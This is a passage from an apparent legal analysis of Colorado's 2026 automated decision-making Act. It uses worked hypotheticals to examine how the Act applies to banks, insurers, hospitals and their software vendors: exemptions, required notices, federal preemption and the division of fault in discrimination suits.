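| How little profit he brings the bank | Probably yes |
| Fraud and overdraft risk in a single number | Unclear |

The last row is the hardest because the Act excludes "activities relating to technologies used for" fraud prevention. Read literally, this excludes every activity relating to a bank's fraud program, so a bank could escape the Act by also using that program for other purposes. A court would more likely ask what the bank used the score for in this case. If one score combines both risks, the bank may be unable to show which one led to the closure, so it should ask its vendor for separate scores.

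The split also changed the treatment of facial recognition. Under the March draft, a bank could use the exclusion for facial recognition only if the technology's sole purpose was to confirm that a person was who he claimed to be. The Act applies that limit to sanctions compliance but not to fraud prevention. Suppose the bank's cameras compare every visitor with photographs of suspected fraudsters and wrongly match the waiter. The exclusion would not have covered that technology under the March draft, but it appears to cover it under the Act. The legislature may not have intended this. The sanctions clause also cites laws on money laundering and identity theft, which suggests that someone divided the original sentence in a hurry.

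### Closing the account without revealing a report

Federal law requires banks to report suspicious transactions to the Treasury and forbids them from telling the customer about the report. Neither version of the Colorado text requires a disclosure that federal law prohibits, or one that would compromise a legally required programme against money laundering or fraud.

A separate subsection still creates a risk for the bank. It lets a deployer withhold information protected by law but requires the deployer to notify the consumer that it has done so. Telling the waiter that the bank is withholding information protected by federal law might reveal that the bank had reported him. The bank should rely on the exception for prohibited disclosures, which doesn't require this notice, and keep a confidential record of its reasons.

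A decision that the Act excludes can still be unlawful discrimination. If the program flagged customers because their names sounded Arabic, the waiter could sue the bank under CADA's public accommodations rules. But the fault section applies only to consequential decisions, and the Act's definition of that term excludes closures of this kind, so the bank couldn't use the section to make the vendor bear part of the fault.

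The ban on indemnities would not apply either, because it covers only damages under the section. If a bank had promised to cover its vendor's losses, nothing in the Act would void that promise, so the bank could be worse off in a money-laundering case than in an ordinary one. Banks that reviewed only their vendor contracts for lending tools should also check those for monitoring programs.

### What counts as a financial service

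Neither version of the statute defines "financial or lending service". The August draft defined it as extending credit, transmitting or exchanging funds, providing deposit or checking accounts, cashing checks, or offering instalment plans. That definition would cover the driver's loan, the waiter's account, and a payment app that freezes a transfer for any reason other than fraud.

The definition didn't mention debt collection, although one of the draft's examples covered it. In that example, a bank sends a customer's overdue credit card debt to collections because a program predicts from his location, credit score and payment history that he won't repay. ECOA does not normally require a notice when a lender acts on an account in default, so the bank has to send the full Colorado letter and explain those inferences.

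The draft warned that its examples do not show that using such data is legal. A letter that lists a customer's location as a reason for sending his debt to collections could give a lawyer the first evidence for a discrimination claim, since where people live often correlates with race. A bank that doesn't want to disclose that reason should probably not use location in the program.

PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules closed the gap in the definition by expressly including loan servicing and debt collection, which brings automated decisions about existing accounts into banks' compliance work. A servicer that uses a program to decide who qualifies for a reduced repayment plan now has to consider whether a refusal is an adverse outcome. The Act somewhat supports this reading, because its rule on credit notices already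 refers to the "servicing" of credit.

### The exemption that banks lost

The 2024 Act treated a bank or credit union as fully compliant if it was subject to examination under published guidance on high-risk AI systems. The exemption also covered its affiliates and subsidiaries. The guidance had to be at least substantially equivalent to the Act, and it had to require the institution to regularly audit its AI systems for compliance with discrimination law and to mitigate any algorithmic discrimination they caused or might foreseeably cause.

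Probably no bank met these conditions. Federal supervisors had general guidance on testing models and managing vendors, but it didn't require regular discrimination audits of AI systems. The OCC's retreat from disparate impact made it even harder to argue that a bank met the conditions, because the 2024 Act also covered unlawful unequal effects. A bank could have argued that its fair-lending examinations were equivalent to such audits, but skipping the Act's impact assessments on that basis would have been risky.

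Neither the March draft nor the 2026 Act exempts supervised banks, although both treat many insurers as compliant. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) wrote in May that removing the exemptions brings into scope many entities that had so far avoided state regulation of these tools. This is true of the text, but banks lost less than it suggests because the old exemption was conditional. A bank that failed to meet the conditions would have had to carry out the risk programs and yearly assessments in the 2024 Act. Under the 2026 Act, every bank must provide notices and reviews but does not have to carry out those assessments.

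The change simplifies the law for banks' partners. For many online loans, a financial technology ("fintech") company runs the website and calculates the applicant's score, while a bank makes the loan. The 2024 exemption could have covered the bank but not an independent fintech company. Under the 2026 Act, the bank is a deployer if it relies on the score, and the fintech company is a developer if it supplies the program that calculates it. The fintech company may also be a deployer if it uses the program itself to reject applicants.

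If both companies are deployers, each could assume the other is sending the letter. Their contract should assign that job to one of them and require the other to hand over the reasons in time. The contract doesn't bind the attorney general, who can still pursue either one if the driver hears nothing.

Vendors can expect more questions from banks. An exempt bank could have filed a vendor's documents without studying them, but a bank that has to write to the waiter about an overdraft prediction needs to understand how the program made it. Small banks have the least power to demand that information and the fewest staff to interpret it.

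### What bank supervisors expect of outside models

Federal supervisors were asking similar questions long before Colorado legislated. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the OCC asked banks to test whether a model works as intended, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. For purchased models, the agencies also told banks to obtain evidence from the vendor on how it developed and tested the product. In October 2025 the OCC told community banks that they need not validate every model each year and could match their testing to their risks.

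The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued joint guidance on outside suppliers in June 2023. Under the guidance, a bank remains responsible for complying with the law when it hires another company. The guidance advises banks to investigate a supplier before signing a contract, negotiate access to information and monitor the supplier's performance afterwards. It is not binding law, but examiners can criticise a bank that manages its suppliers badly.

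A bank that followed this advice would have much of what Colorado requires, including the vendor's documents, a record of the model's limitations and someone who understands the program well enough to review a refusal. If a borrower sued, those records could also help the bank argue for a smaller share of the fault. The bank probably couldn't use a favourable examination report this way, because such reports are confidential and banks generally need the regulator's permission to disclose them.

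The 2023 federal guidance suggests that banks consider having suppliers indemnify them for the supplier's own misconduct. Colorado's 2026 Act probably permits such a promise, but a court could read the Act to void it in a discrimination case, so a bank using a national contract template should draft a separate clause for Colorado.

### Whether federal law overrides the Act

A national bank could argue that federal banking law displaces Colorado's rules. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a state consumer financial law does not apply to a national bank if it prevents or significantly interferes with the bank's exercise of its powers. The US Supreme Court held in *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024) that courts must decide this by comparing the state law with the laws in the Court's earlier cases, and it did not adopt a simple rule for or against the banks.

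The bank's best support comes from OCC regulations, which list state requirements for particular disclosures among the laws that do not apply to a national bank's lending and deposit-taking. The state would reply that an extra paragraph in a letter hardly interferes with making loans, and that the Act applies to landlords and employers as well as banks. The human review duty is more of a burden, but the state would point out that a bank must provide review only to the extent commercially reasonable. National banks have a serious argument against the notice requirements, but it does not justify ignoring the Act before a court has ruled.

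Dodd-Frank does not extend this protection to a national bank's subsidiaries, affiliates or agents, so a fintech company or software vendor can't avoid Colorado law by working for a national bank. State-chartered banks don't have a national bank's powers. If a national bank won, its vendor could still have to produce documents for the bank, which would have no state duty to use them.

Any lender could make a narrower argument under the FCRA, which bars states from imposing requirements on the subject matter of its rules for notices after an adverse action. The lender would argue that the letter Colorado would require it to send the driver deals with that subject. The state would respond that the letter is about automated tools, whether or not the lender used a credit report. The lender's argument is strongest where the score comes entirely from a credit report. It doesn't help the waiter's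 bank, which used only its own records. ECOA is less useful to lenders because it expressly allows state laws that protect applicants better.

Even where the Act binds a national bank, federal law limits how the attorney general can enforce it. The Supreme Court held in *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009) that a state attorney general may sue a national bank to enforce a valid state law but may not use the state's own subpoenas to inspect the bank's records. The attorney general might therefore have to sue a national bank before seeing documents that he could demand from a state-licensed lender without suing.

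### What financial groups told the attorney general

Industry groups mostly asked the attorney general to accept what their members already do. The American Fintech Council's *Response Regarding the Implementation of Senate Bill 26-189* argued that federal law already governs fair lending, disclosures, model governance and oversight of suppliers. It asked the attorney general not to impose duplicate obligations where substantially similar protections exist.

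This argument is persuasive for the reasons lenders give after refusing credit, and the August draft largely adopted it. It is much less persuasive for the waiter, who gets no explanation under federal law, or for human review, which ECOA does not require. The Council's reliance on federal fair-lending oversight also looks weaker now that federal agencies are withdrawing from claims over unintended bias.

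The American Financial Services Association, which represents consumer lenders, used part of its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026) to thank the department for engaging with its July comments and to note that the August deadlines for answering consumers' requests matched California's. Securities firms also commented, through SIFMA's *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), although the August definition of financial services did not list brokerage accounts or investment advice.

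In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's letter, Crenshaw objected to disclosing scores, including credit and fraud scores, and asked the attorney general to require disclosure only of the categories of data behind them. This goes too far for credit scores, since the FCRA already requires lenders to disclose a score they used to refuse someone. The objection is stronger for fraud scores, because a thief who learned his score could adjust his behaviour until it fell. But most decisions based on fraud scores fall outside the Act. The objection therefore matters mainly for a score like the waiter's, if that score mixes fraud risk with ordinary business risk and the bank can't separate the two.

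## Insurance: a premium set with an outside model

The 2026 Act removes the exemption for banks but keeps the one for insurers. Colorado has had a separate statute on insurers' use of outside data and algorithms since 2021, and the Act leaves most automated decisions about premiums, coverage and claims to that statute.

Suppose a nursing-home cook in Aurora applies for car insurance on 3 May 2027. The insurer licenses a model that scores drivers from 1 to 100 using their credit history, their neighbourhood and driving data from a phone app. The model treats driving after midnight as a risk, and she drives home from late shifts. She scores 81, so the insurer charges her $2,400 a year, compared with $1,800 for a driver with an average score.

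### The 2021 insurance statute

Section 10-3-1104.9 of the insurance code, *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (Colorado Revised Statutes, 2021), forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly because of a person's race, colour, religion, national or ethnic origin, disability, sex, sexual orientation, or gender identity or expression. The ban covers marketing, pricing, claims and underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms). Age is not on the list, so a 75-year-old would have to challenge a high premium under another law.

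The statute specifically covers external consumer data, such as credit scores, social media habits and purchases, which insurers use to supplement their traditional methods. Using this data, or a model built on it, is unfair discrimination if the data or model correlates with a protected trait, the result is disproportionately bad for people with that trait, and the result exceeds "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", which includes the insurer's losses.

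Suppose Black drivers pay 20% more than white drivers on average under the vendor's model. If their claims also cost the insurer 20% more, the difference is probably lawful. If their claims cost only 8% more, claims explain less than half of the difference, and the insurer has probably broken the law even if nobody intended it. The statute leaves the insurance commissioner to set rules on how to measure the gap and how large a gap is too large.

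### What the regulation requires

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) covers individual life insurance, private passenger car insurance and health benefit plans. The 2023 original applied only to life insurers. The extension, which Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) traces to a December 2024 draft, took effect on 15 October 2025. The amended version also names telematics, the driving data that insurers collect from phones and cars, as external data. The Casualty Actuarial Society notes that this brings usage-based insurance, such as the cook's policy, clearly within the regulation.

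A car insurer that uses external data must have a system for governing it, overseen by the board or a board committee. It must keep an inventory of every data source and model, with version numbers, purposes and outputs, and explain any material change to the inventory. It must also monitor its models for drift, the loss of accuracy as conditions change.

If the cook complains, the insurer's procedures must give her the information she needs "to take meaningful action" after an adverse decision. The regulation sets no deadline for this and doesn't require the insurer to name the vendor, so she may learn less than a rejected tenant or borrower would.

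Every year the insurer files a report of up to ten pages, in which an officer attests that the insurer complies. Car and health insurers had to file their first full report by 1 July 2026. An insurer that can't attest to compliance must submit a plan to correct the problem. The commissioner can impose civil penalties, order the insurer to stop a practice, or suspend or revoke its licence.

### The missing test

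The regulation requires insurers to correct unfair racial discrimination that they detect through the Division's prescribed tests, but the Division has not yet adopted any tests. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, life, car and health insurers may therefore omit the description of quantitative testing from their annual reports until testing rules exist. An earlier version, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004*, covered only life insurers' December 2024 reports.

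In 2023, the Colorado Division of Insurance drafted a testing rule for life insurers that included a section on estimating people's race and ethnicity. Insurers need estimates because the statute does not require them to ask applicants for this information. The estimates usually rely on names and addresses. They are often wrong about individuals but can reveal a pattern across thousands of policies.

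Without a testing rule, the insurer might never calculate the 20% and 8% in the example. It might also argue that the ban on discriminating through external data has no force yet, because that part of the statute applies "pursuant to rules adopted by the commissioner". The commissioner could answer that the general ban on unfair discrimination has no such condition. The commissioner's argument is better, but a court would still have to decide how large a price difference is too large.

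The lack of a test also matters to vendors. The statute requires the rules to let insurers use data and models that the Division has assessed and found not to be unfairly discriminatory. A vendor with that approval could advertise it to every car insurer in the state. Until the Division creates a way to grant this approval, each insurer has to judge the same model for itself.

### How the insurer answers for its vendor

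Under the regulation, an insurer that uses a vendor "remains responsible" for meeting all the governance requirements, including producing any documents the Division needs. It must also document how it chooses and oversees its vendors. If the cook's insurer can't explain the model because the vendor won't share the details, the penalty falls on the insurer rather than the vendor, which has no insurance licence to lose.

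A vendor worried about its trade secrets can send documents directly to the Division. This satisfies the Division's request, but the insurer's officer may then have to attest to the governance of a model whose documentation the officer has never seen. An insurer would be wise to reserve the right to see enough of the documentation to check the attestation, even if only the Division receives the full version.

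### Exempt because another law applies

The Colorado AI Policy Working Group proposed treating an insurer subject to the 2021 statute as compliant with the new law "in the practice of insurance," and the General Assembly kept this rule. The insurer therefore owes the cook no notice, explanation or human review under the 2026 Act, however much the model raised her premium.

An insurer qualifies if it is *subject to* the statute, even if it violates it. A car insurer that ignored the July 2026 deadline, for example, would still be exempt from the Act's notices. The attorney general could have disputed this under the March draft, which required disclosures from an insurer that "has not met the deemed compliance standard", because that wording suggests an insurer must do something to meet the standard. The legislature changed the wording to "is not deemed in compliance", which depends more clearly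 on the insurer's status.

The exemption also covers insurers that have few duties under the regulation. An insurer that uses no external data can skip the governance requirements by attesting to that fact each year. It could then price policies with a machine-learning model built entirely on its own claims records without having to meet the governance requirements or give the Act's notices.

| Type of insurance | 2021 statute | Governance regulation | Notices under the 2026 Act |
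|---|---|---|---|
| Individual life, private passenger car | Applies | Applies if the insurer uses external data | None |
| Health benefit plans | Applies | Applies if the insurer uses external data | Mostly none |
| Homeowners, renters | Applies | Does not apply | Probably none |
| Title insurance, surety bonds | Does not apply | Does not apply | Letter after an adverse outcome |

If an insurer refuses to cover a homeowner because of a vendor's wildfire score, the homeowner could argue that the insurer is not subject to any "requirements" until the commissioner writes rules for homeowners insurance. The insurer would reply that the general ban covers every insurance practice and that the statute's listed exclusions do not include homeowners insurance, and it would probably win. The homeowner might still get a notice under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, but only if the insurer relied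 on a consumer report.

The 2026 Act lets the commissioner fill this gap by adopting rules on what insurers must tell consumers. The power took effect when Polis signed the Act, but the commissioner does not appear to have used it yet.

### The fallback duty and the insurer's own hiring

The 2021 statute excludes title insurance, surety bonds and most commercial insurance, though it covers some small-business policies with premiums of $10,000 a year or less. Where the statute excludes a line of insurance, both versions of the new law still impose a duty on the insurer. If an automated score leads a title insurer to refuse to cover a home buyer against defects in ownership, the insurer must, to the extent applicable, send the buyer the letter the Act requires after an adverse outcome.

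Neither version specifies whether the title insurer must also give advance notice and offer human review. If it had to, the fallback would be almost pointless, because an insurer with no exemption would already have to send the letter as an ordinary deployer. So the insurer probably only has to send the letter. But under the 2026 Act the letter must explain the buyer's rights to correction and review, so a buyer could argue that she has those rights. A cautious title insurer would offer her a review, which should cost little if the insurer refuses few policies.

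Both versions expressly exclude an insurer's own hiring from the exemption. If the car insurer uses a program to rank applicants for a claims adjuster's job, it must give them the same notices as any other employer. Neither version mentions an insurer's other businesses, but the words "in the practice of insurance" should exclude those too. A life insurer that owns apartment buildings, for example, would have to tell a rejected rental applicant about a screening score.

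### Whether the cook can sue for discrimination

The exemption does not protect the insurer from a discrimination claim, because complying with the Act is no defence under other laws. But the cook will have difficulty finding a law that lets her sue over a premium.

The 2021 statute lets the commissioner investigate insurers but does not expressly give policyholders a right to sue. She could try suing under CADA's public accommodations rules. The insurer would answer that the legislature dealt with insurance pricing in the insurance code, which allows price differences that losses justify. Her claim would be reasonably strong if the insurer had refused Black customers outright, but much weaker for an unintended difference in price. A federal law from 1866 also forbids racial discrimination in making contracts, but she would have to prove intent.

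If a court accepted a CADA claim, it should be able to divide fault between the insurer and the vendor. The insurer would still be a deployer, and being treated as compliant with the Act does not exempt it from the section on fault. The insurer might welcome this, since it could then try to pass part of the damages to the vendor.

The cook would have trouble getting evidence, because the 2021 statute makes documents that the Division obtains from insurers confidential and bars their discovery or use as evidence in private lawsuits. She could argue that the statute protects only the Division's copies, so the insurer must still hand over its own. The insurer would say that the protection covers the documents wherever they are. She would have a better chance of getting the vendor's ordinary manual, because the vendor wrote it for customers and not for the Division.

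### Whether the vendor still owes that manual

The 2024 Act treated an insurer, a fraternal benefit society (a members' organisation that provides insurance) or "a developer of an artificial intelligence system used by an insurer" as fully compliant if it was subject to the 2021 statute and the commissioner's rules. But the 2021 statute binds only insurers, so a software vendor could hardly be subject to it. A vendor could have argued that the legislature must have meant the reference to developers to protect somebody, and that it was subject to the rules indirectly, through its customers. Relying on this argument would have been risky because the 2024 Act made the vendor prove that it qualified.

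The new law's exemption covers only insurers and their affiliated entities. The cook's insurer is exempt, but its vendor is an ordinary developer and probably has to supply the documents listed in section 6-1-1702. The attorney general could then sue the vendor for failing to send the insurer a manual, even though he could not sue the insurer for failing to write to the cook.

This insurer doesn't have to write notices, but only one item on the manual's list, the information a deployer needs for its notices, is solely for that purpose. The other items also help the insurer use and monitor the model, as the insurance regulation requires. That weakens any objection from the vendor that the manual exists to help deployers write notices, as does the fact that the legislature dropped developers from the exemption.

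A vendor could also argue that a model that only adjusts prices doesn't influence a consequential decision. A higher premium, like a higher interest rate, counts only if it is likely to restrict access materially, and an extra $50 a month may not stop the cook from buying insurance. But the Act lists pricing as part of insurance, and a model that raises some drivers' premiums by a third will probably price a few of them out, so a vendor that sells to every kind of driver shouldn't count on this argument.

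Companies that sell only data have a better case that they have no duties under the Act. The Act covers technology that processes personal data and components meant for that technology, but it does not define "component". A firm that sells raw court records could argue that it supplies information, not technology. That argument would be harder to make for a firm that turns driving data into a risk score for insurers.

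The exemption covers an insurer's affiliates only if they are subject to the 2021 statute, so it does not cover an analytics subsidiary that sells models but no insurance. If the subsidiary builds models only for its parent, it is probably not a developer. If it also licenses them to a rival insurer, it probably has to give that insurer instructions for using them.

### National regulators turn to vendors

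Other states also have trouble supervising insurers that use someone else's models. State regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose proposals are not binding until states act on them. Regulators from Colorado, Florida, Iowa, Pennsylvania and Vermont wrote a first draft on vendors, according to the NAIC (2025). Jason Lapham of Colorado chairs the working group responsible for the draft.

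The NAIC's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025), released for comment that December, covered pricing, underwriting, claims, utilisation reviews, marketing and fraud detection. Foley's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* describes compulsory registration with state insurance departments as a key part of the framework. The life insurers' trade group objected in *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure* (Gyger and Bayerle, 2026), which called a compulsory framework "unnecessary" because the NAIC had already published guidance on outside AI systems.

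By March the group had agreed to start with a registry and a consistent national approach to pricing and underwriting, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). Foley's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026) reported that industry comments might lead the group to narrow the registration requirements.

It did narrow them. The NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), dated 8 July, covers only pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, which includes car insurance but not life or health. Registration is now voluntary. A vendor that registers would have to:

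- describe its governance, and the purpose, inputs, limitations and validation of its models
- answer regulators' questions within set times
- report material changes to its data and models
- have a senior leader attest each year that its products comply with insurance law wherever insurers use them

If a vendor refuses to give a regulator information about a model, the regulator may bar every property and casualty insurer in Colorado from using that model, even if the vendor never registered. A vendor with thirty of these insurers as customers would lose all of them for that product, which would probably hurt it more than a fine.

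The annual attestation would also expose vendors to new legal risks. Vendors can currently tell insurers that checking for legal compliance is the insurer's job. Once a vendor's own executive has attested that the model complies with Colorado law, an insurer that wants the vendor to share a loss could use that attestation as evidence. The insurer might have trouble getting a copy, because the draft treats vendors' registry submissions as confidential, though some states may need new laws to protect that confidentiality.

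Under the draft, insurers would remain "fully responsible" for complying with the law and would still have to check that a model suits their own customers. On 12 August the working group was still discussing comments, according to the NAIC's August summary. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the NAIC is also broadening a pilot program for evaluating how insurers use AI.

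### Who pays if the premium was unlawful

The insurer keeps most of the legal risk in pricing under the 2021 statute. The 2026 Act moves a little of it to the vendor, which must document its model and might have to pay part of the damages if a law allows a policyholder to sue.

Suppose the commissioner finds that the vendor's model overcharges Black drivers and fines the insurer $200,000. The Act's rule on dividing fault applies to discrimination lawsuits, and the statute that authorizes the fine binds only the insurer, so the insurer can recover from the vendor only if their contract allows it. The Act's ban on indemnity clauses doesn't stop the vendor from promising to reimburse a fine caused by a flaw in its model, though a court might refuse to enforce that promise on other public policy grounds. If the contract also caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees of $60,000, the insurer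 bears the other $140,000 and still has to find a new way to price its policies.

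## Health care: a hospital's tool and a health plan's denial

Health insurers use algorithms to decide which treatments to pay for and what premiums to charge, and hospitals use them to choose which patients get extra care. The 2026 Act rarely requires either to explain the result to the patient, because it exempts most organisations that a federal health privacy law regulates. But that exemption does not cover the section on dividing fault, so a hospital and its software vendor may still have to argue in court over who pays for a discriminatory decision.

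A hospital in Durango, for example, has 4,000 patients with diabetes and can offer 200 of them a nurse who calls every week. It buys a tool that ranks all 4,000 by how much their care will probably cost next year, and offers the nurse to the top 200. One patient, a Navajo welder, gets most of his care at a tribal clinic, and those visits don't appear in the hospital's records. The tool therefore predicts a low cost for him and ranks him 1,900th, although his diabetes is worse than that of many people in the top 200. He gets no nurse and never learns that the hospital ranked him.

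The other patient is a baker in Longmont who breaks her hip. She bought her own health plan, which uses an algorithm that compares her with past patients and predicts she needs 16 days in a rehabilitation centre. The plan stops paying after the sixteenth day, though her doctor says she can't yet climb the stairs to her flat.

### Covered entities and business associates

The federal privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its "covered entities" are health plans, clearinghouses that convert billing data into standard formats, and health-care providers that send information electronically for purposes such as insurance claims. The Durango hospital and the baker's plan are both covered entities. A clinic that never bills an insurer usually isn't one.

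A *business associate* is an outside company that handles identifiable patient information for a covered entity, for instance to process claims or analyse records. Many AI vendors qualify because their tools run on patient data. The Durango vendor is a business associate if it receives the hospital's records and sends back a ranking. It generally isn't one if the hospital runs the software on its own computers and the vendor never has access to the records.

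The Colorado AI Policy Working Group proposed to exempt covered entities from the new law, except for employment decisions. Its draft does the same for business associates, but only for services they provide to a covered entity. If the Durango vendor also sold its tool to a chain of gyms, the exemption would not cover that sale.

The draft also refers to organisations subject to the Health Care Availability Act, Colorado's medical malpractice statute. The sentence is too garbled to tell exactly whom this adds, but it may have been meant to include clinics outside HIPAA. The legislature left the reference out.

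Under the 2026 Act, a vendor that holds the hospital's patient records doesn't have to supply the documents that other developers owe, while a vendor that never sees those records may have to. The difference arises because the Act uses a privacy law to decide who is exempt. It makes little sense as a rule about AI, since the hospital needs the documents in either case.

Lawyers disagree about whether health care fares better under the rewrite than under the 2024 Act. Manatt's *CO Enacts "High-Risk" AI Law Regulating Deployers and Developers* noted that the 2024 Act would cover hospitals, insurers and digital health companies unless they were exempt. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains that the old law's HIPAA exemption applied only in limited circumstances, such as when a provider was carrying out an AI recommendation. But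 Snell & Wilmer's *Colorado's Three-Front AI Healthcare Landscape Has Shifted* (2026) calls the old exemptions broad and the new ones narrower.

Snell & Wilmer is right that the exemption for software certified under a federal health-records program is gone, but Ropes & Gray's account fits the hospital's ranking better. The 2024 Act would probably have treated a tool that decides who gets a nurse as high-risk, and the hospital would have had to complete an impact assessment and give notices. The 2026 Act requires neither an assessment nor a notice for this tool.

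### What a hospital still has to tell patients

A covered entity must give patients a general notice that it uses "advanced technologies", including covered ADMT. The hospital can put this in its leaflet on patients' rights and doesn't have to mention the diabetes ranking. Shook, Hardy & Bacon said the draft's exemption applies "provided" that health-care organisations give this notice. Neither version makes the notice a condition of the exemption, so a hospital that doesn't give it breaks the law but is still exempt.

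The rules on financial assistance are more specific. If the hospital uses a covered ADMT to decide whether a patient qualifies for free or discounted care, it must give the patient:

- a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it
- the types of information about the patient that the hospital relied on, apart from trade secrets and other protected information
- instructions for correcting inaccurate personal data
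- instructions for requesting human review or reconsideration, where applicable

These decisions involve a lot of money. The Colorado Hospital Association's *Legislative Session Recap 2026* (2026) reports that charity care at the state's hospitals has risen by $208 million, or 112%, since 2021. If the tool counts a patient's one-off overtime as regular income and refuses her a discount on a $14,000 bill, she needs to know which figure to challenge.

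But the hospital can provide all of this in advance, in a general disclosure. The patient would then have a leaflet describing how the tool usually works and would not get a letter about her overtime. If the hospital instead writes after a refusal, the 2026 Act gives it 30 days, a deadline the March draft didn't include. Neither version requires the hospital to name the tool's developer. The Act's duty to provide human review doesn't apply here either, so a patient's right to have the decision reviewed depends on the hospital's existing appeal process.

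The hospital gets no exemption for hiring. If it uses a tool to rank applicants for a nursing job, it must give them the same notices, explanations and reviews as any other employer would, and the tool's vendor must give the hospital its documents. The employment rules probably don't cover a surgeon who wants permission to operate there without becoming an employee.

The Colorado Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026), a guide for its members, gives 14 May 2026 as the effective date for the provisions on disclosures, consumer rights and enforcement. That date is wrong for nearly all of them. The provisions that took effect in May mainly require the attorney general to write rules, and the duties begin on 1 January 2027.

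The exemption may also disadvantage hospitals, because it makes section 6-1-1706, which contains the 60-day cure period, inapplicable to them. A hospital that leaves out the patient notice violates the Act, and a separate clause makes any violation a deceptive trade practice. On a literal reading, the attorney general could sue a hospital over the notice without first giving it time to fix the problem. Section 6-1-1706 also reserves enforcement to the attorney general, so a patient might argue that the exemption lets her sue a hospital herself under the general consumer protection statute. She would probably lose, because section 6-1-1709 rules out any new private right of action and still applies to hospitals.

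### Hospitals and the fault section

The March draft exempts covered entities from all of part 17, the part of the consumer protection statute that contains the new law. The Colorado General Assembly instead exempted them only from sections 6-1-1701 to 6-1-1706. That exemption leaves out section 6-1-1707, which divides fault between developer and deployer in discrimination suits and voids some indemnity clauses.

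| | March draft | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital ranks patients for extra care | General notice | General notice |
| Hospital refuses financial assistance | Disclosures, with no deadline | Disclosures, in advance or within 30 days of refusal |
| Hospital ranks job applicants | All the usual duties | All the usual duties |
| Patients sue hospital and vendor for discrimination | Existing law only | Existing law, and the court divides fault |
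| Contract makes the hospital pay for the vendor's discrimination | New law does not void it | Void |

The change could matter a great deal to the Durango hospital. CADA's public accommodations rules name hospitals and clinics, so the welder can sue under them, though he may have to prove intent. Suppose he and eleven other Native patients win $240,000 from the hospital and its vendor, the jury divides the fault equally between the two, and the hospital had agreed to indemnify the vendor against all claims.

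Under the March draft, the vendor could demand that the hospital pay the whole $240,000, unless a court refused to enforce the clause on other grounds. The 2026 Act lacks the draft's wider exemption, so the clause is void for these damages and the hospital and vendor each pay $120,000. If a large hospital group had made a small vendor promise to cover the group's own discrimination, the Act would void that promise too.

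It isn't clear that the legislature meant to do this. The drafters may have listed the sections one by one because hospitals still had to follow the patient-notice rules in 6-1-1708, and not thought about 6-1-1707. The Hospital Association's guide describes its members as "generally exempt" and does not mention the fault section. Marmor and colleagues describe them as broadly exempt from "core obligations", which is accurate but easy to misread. Snell & Wilmer warns more clearly that the exemption covers only specified obligations, and advises health-care organisations to review their indemnity clauses.

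A hospital that wanted to avoid the fault section could argue that it can't be a "deployer" under section 6-1-1707 because the definition of that term doesn't apply to it. The definitions are in section 6-1-1701, which is on the list, so "deployer", "developer" and "consequential decision" have no statutory meaning for a covered entity.

This argument would also strip the definitions from section 6-1-1708, which sets out what covered entities must do when they use a "covered ADMT" in a "consequential decision". Those duties would be meaningless without the definitions, so a court would almost certainly apply the definitions to 6-1-1708 and would have little reason not to apply them to 6-1-1707. The court could also point out that the legislature replaced "this part 17" with a list that stops just before the fault section. Still, the text is untidy enough that the first hospital or vendor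 to face a large claim will probably try the argument.

If the hospital misuses the vendor's tool, say by using the diabetes ranking to decide who gets surgery first, the vendor can enforce the hospital's indemnity only if the vendor complied with the documentation section. A business associate is exempt from that section, so the parties could dispute whether the vendor complied. The vendor can avoid that dispute by sending the documents anyway.

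### Medical devices and doctors outside Colorado

The March draft excludes drug companies' research if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees it. The legislature extended this exclusion to device makers' research and, more importantly, to medical devices themselves. A skin clinic that takes only cash is outside HIPAA, but it still owes no notices about an FDA-regulated tool it uses to examine photographs of moles. The Durango ranking tool probably isn't a medical device, because it predicts spending and doesn't diagnose or treat anyone.

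The Act exempts these devices from the same six sections as it does hospitals, but not from the fault section, so Marmor and colleagues are wrong to write that it excludes the devices "entirely". If the mole-reading tool missed cancers more often on dark skin, and patients won a discrimination suit over it, the court could still divide the damages between the clinic and the manufacturer.

The legislature also limited the HIPAA exemption for health-care providers to those "operating from a location within Colorado". A cardiologist in Arizona who treats the welder by video would have to give him the Act's full notices, and the cardiologist's software vendor would have to provide the usual documents. The limit applies only to providers, so an out-of-state health plan that does business in Colorado keeps its exemption.

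ATA Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, objected that a telehealth company often treats Colorado patients through doctors both inside and outside the state. The doctors hold the same Colorado licence, but the company would have to follow two sets of rules. A company with an office in Denver might reply that the company itself is the provider and operates from Colorado wherever its doctors are. This argument has some support, because HIPAA's definition of a provider covers organisations as well as individuals.

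Colorado's hospitals favored the limit. According to The Gazette's *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026), their association supported extra safeguards where no Colorado-based provider oversees an AI tool. The limit also gives the association's members lighter duties than their out-of-state competitors have.

### The lawsuits over refused coverage

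The 2026 Act does not entitle the baker to an explanation. Her plan is a HIPAA covered entity, and the Act also treats it as compliant because of the state's insurance statute. Patients elsewhere have sued three of the largest American health insurers over similar denials, mostly arguing that the insurer broke its promises.

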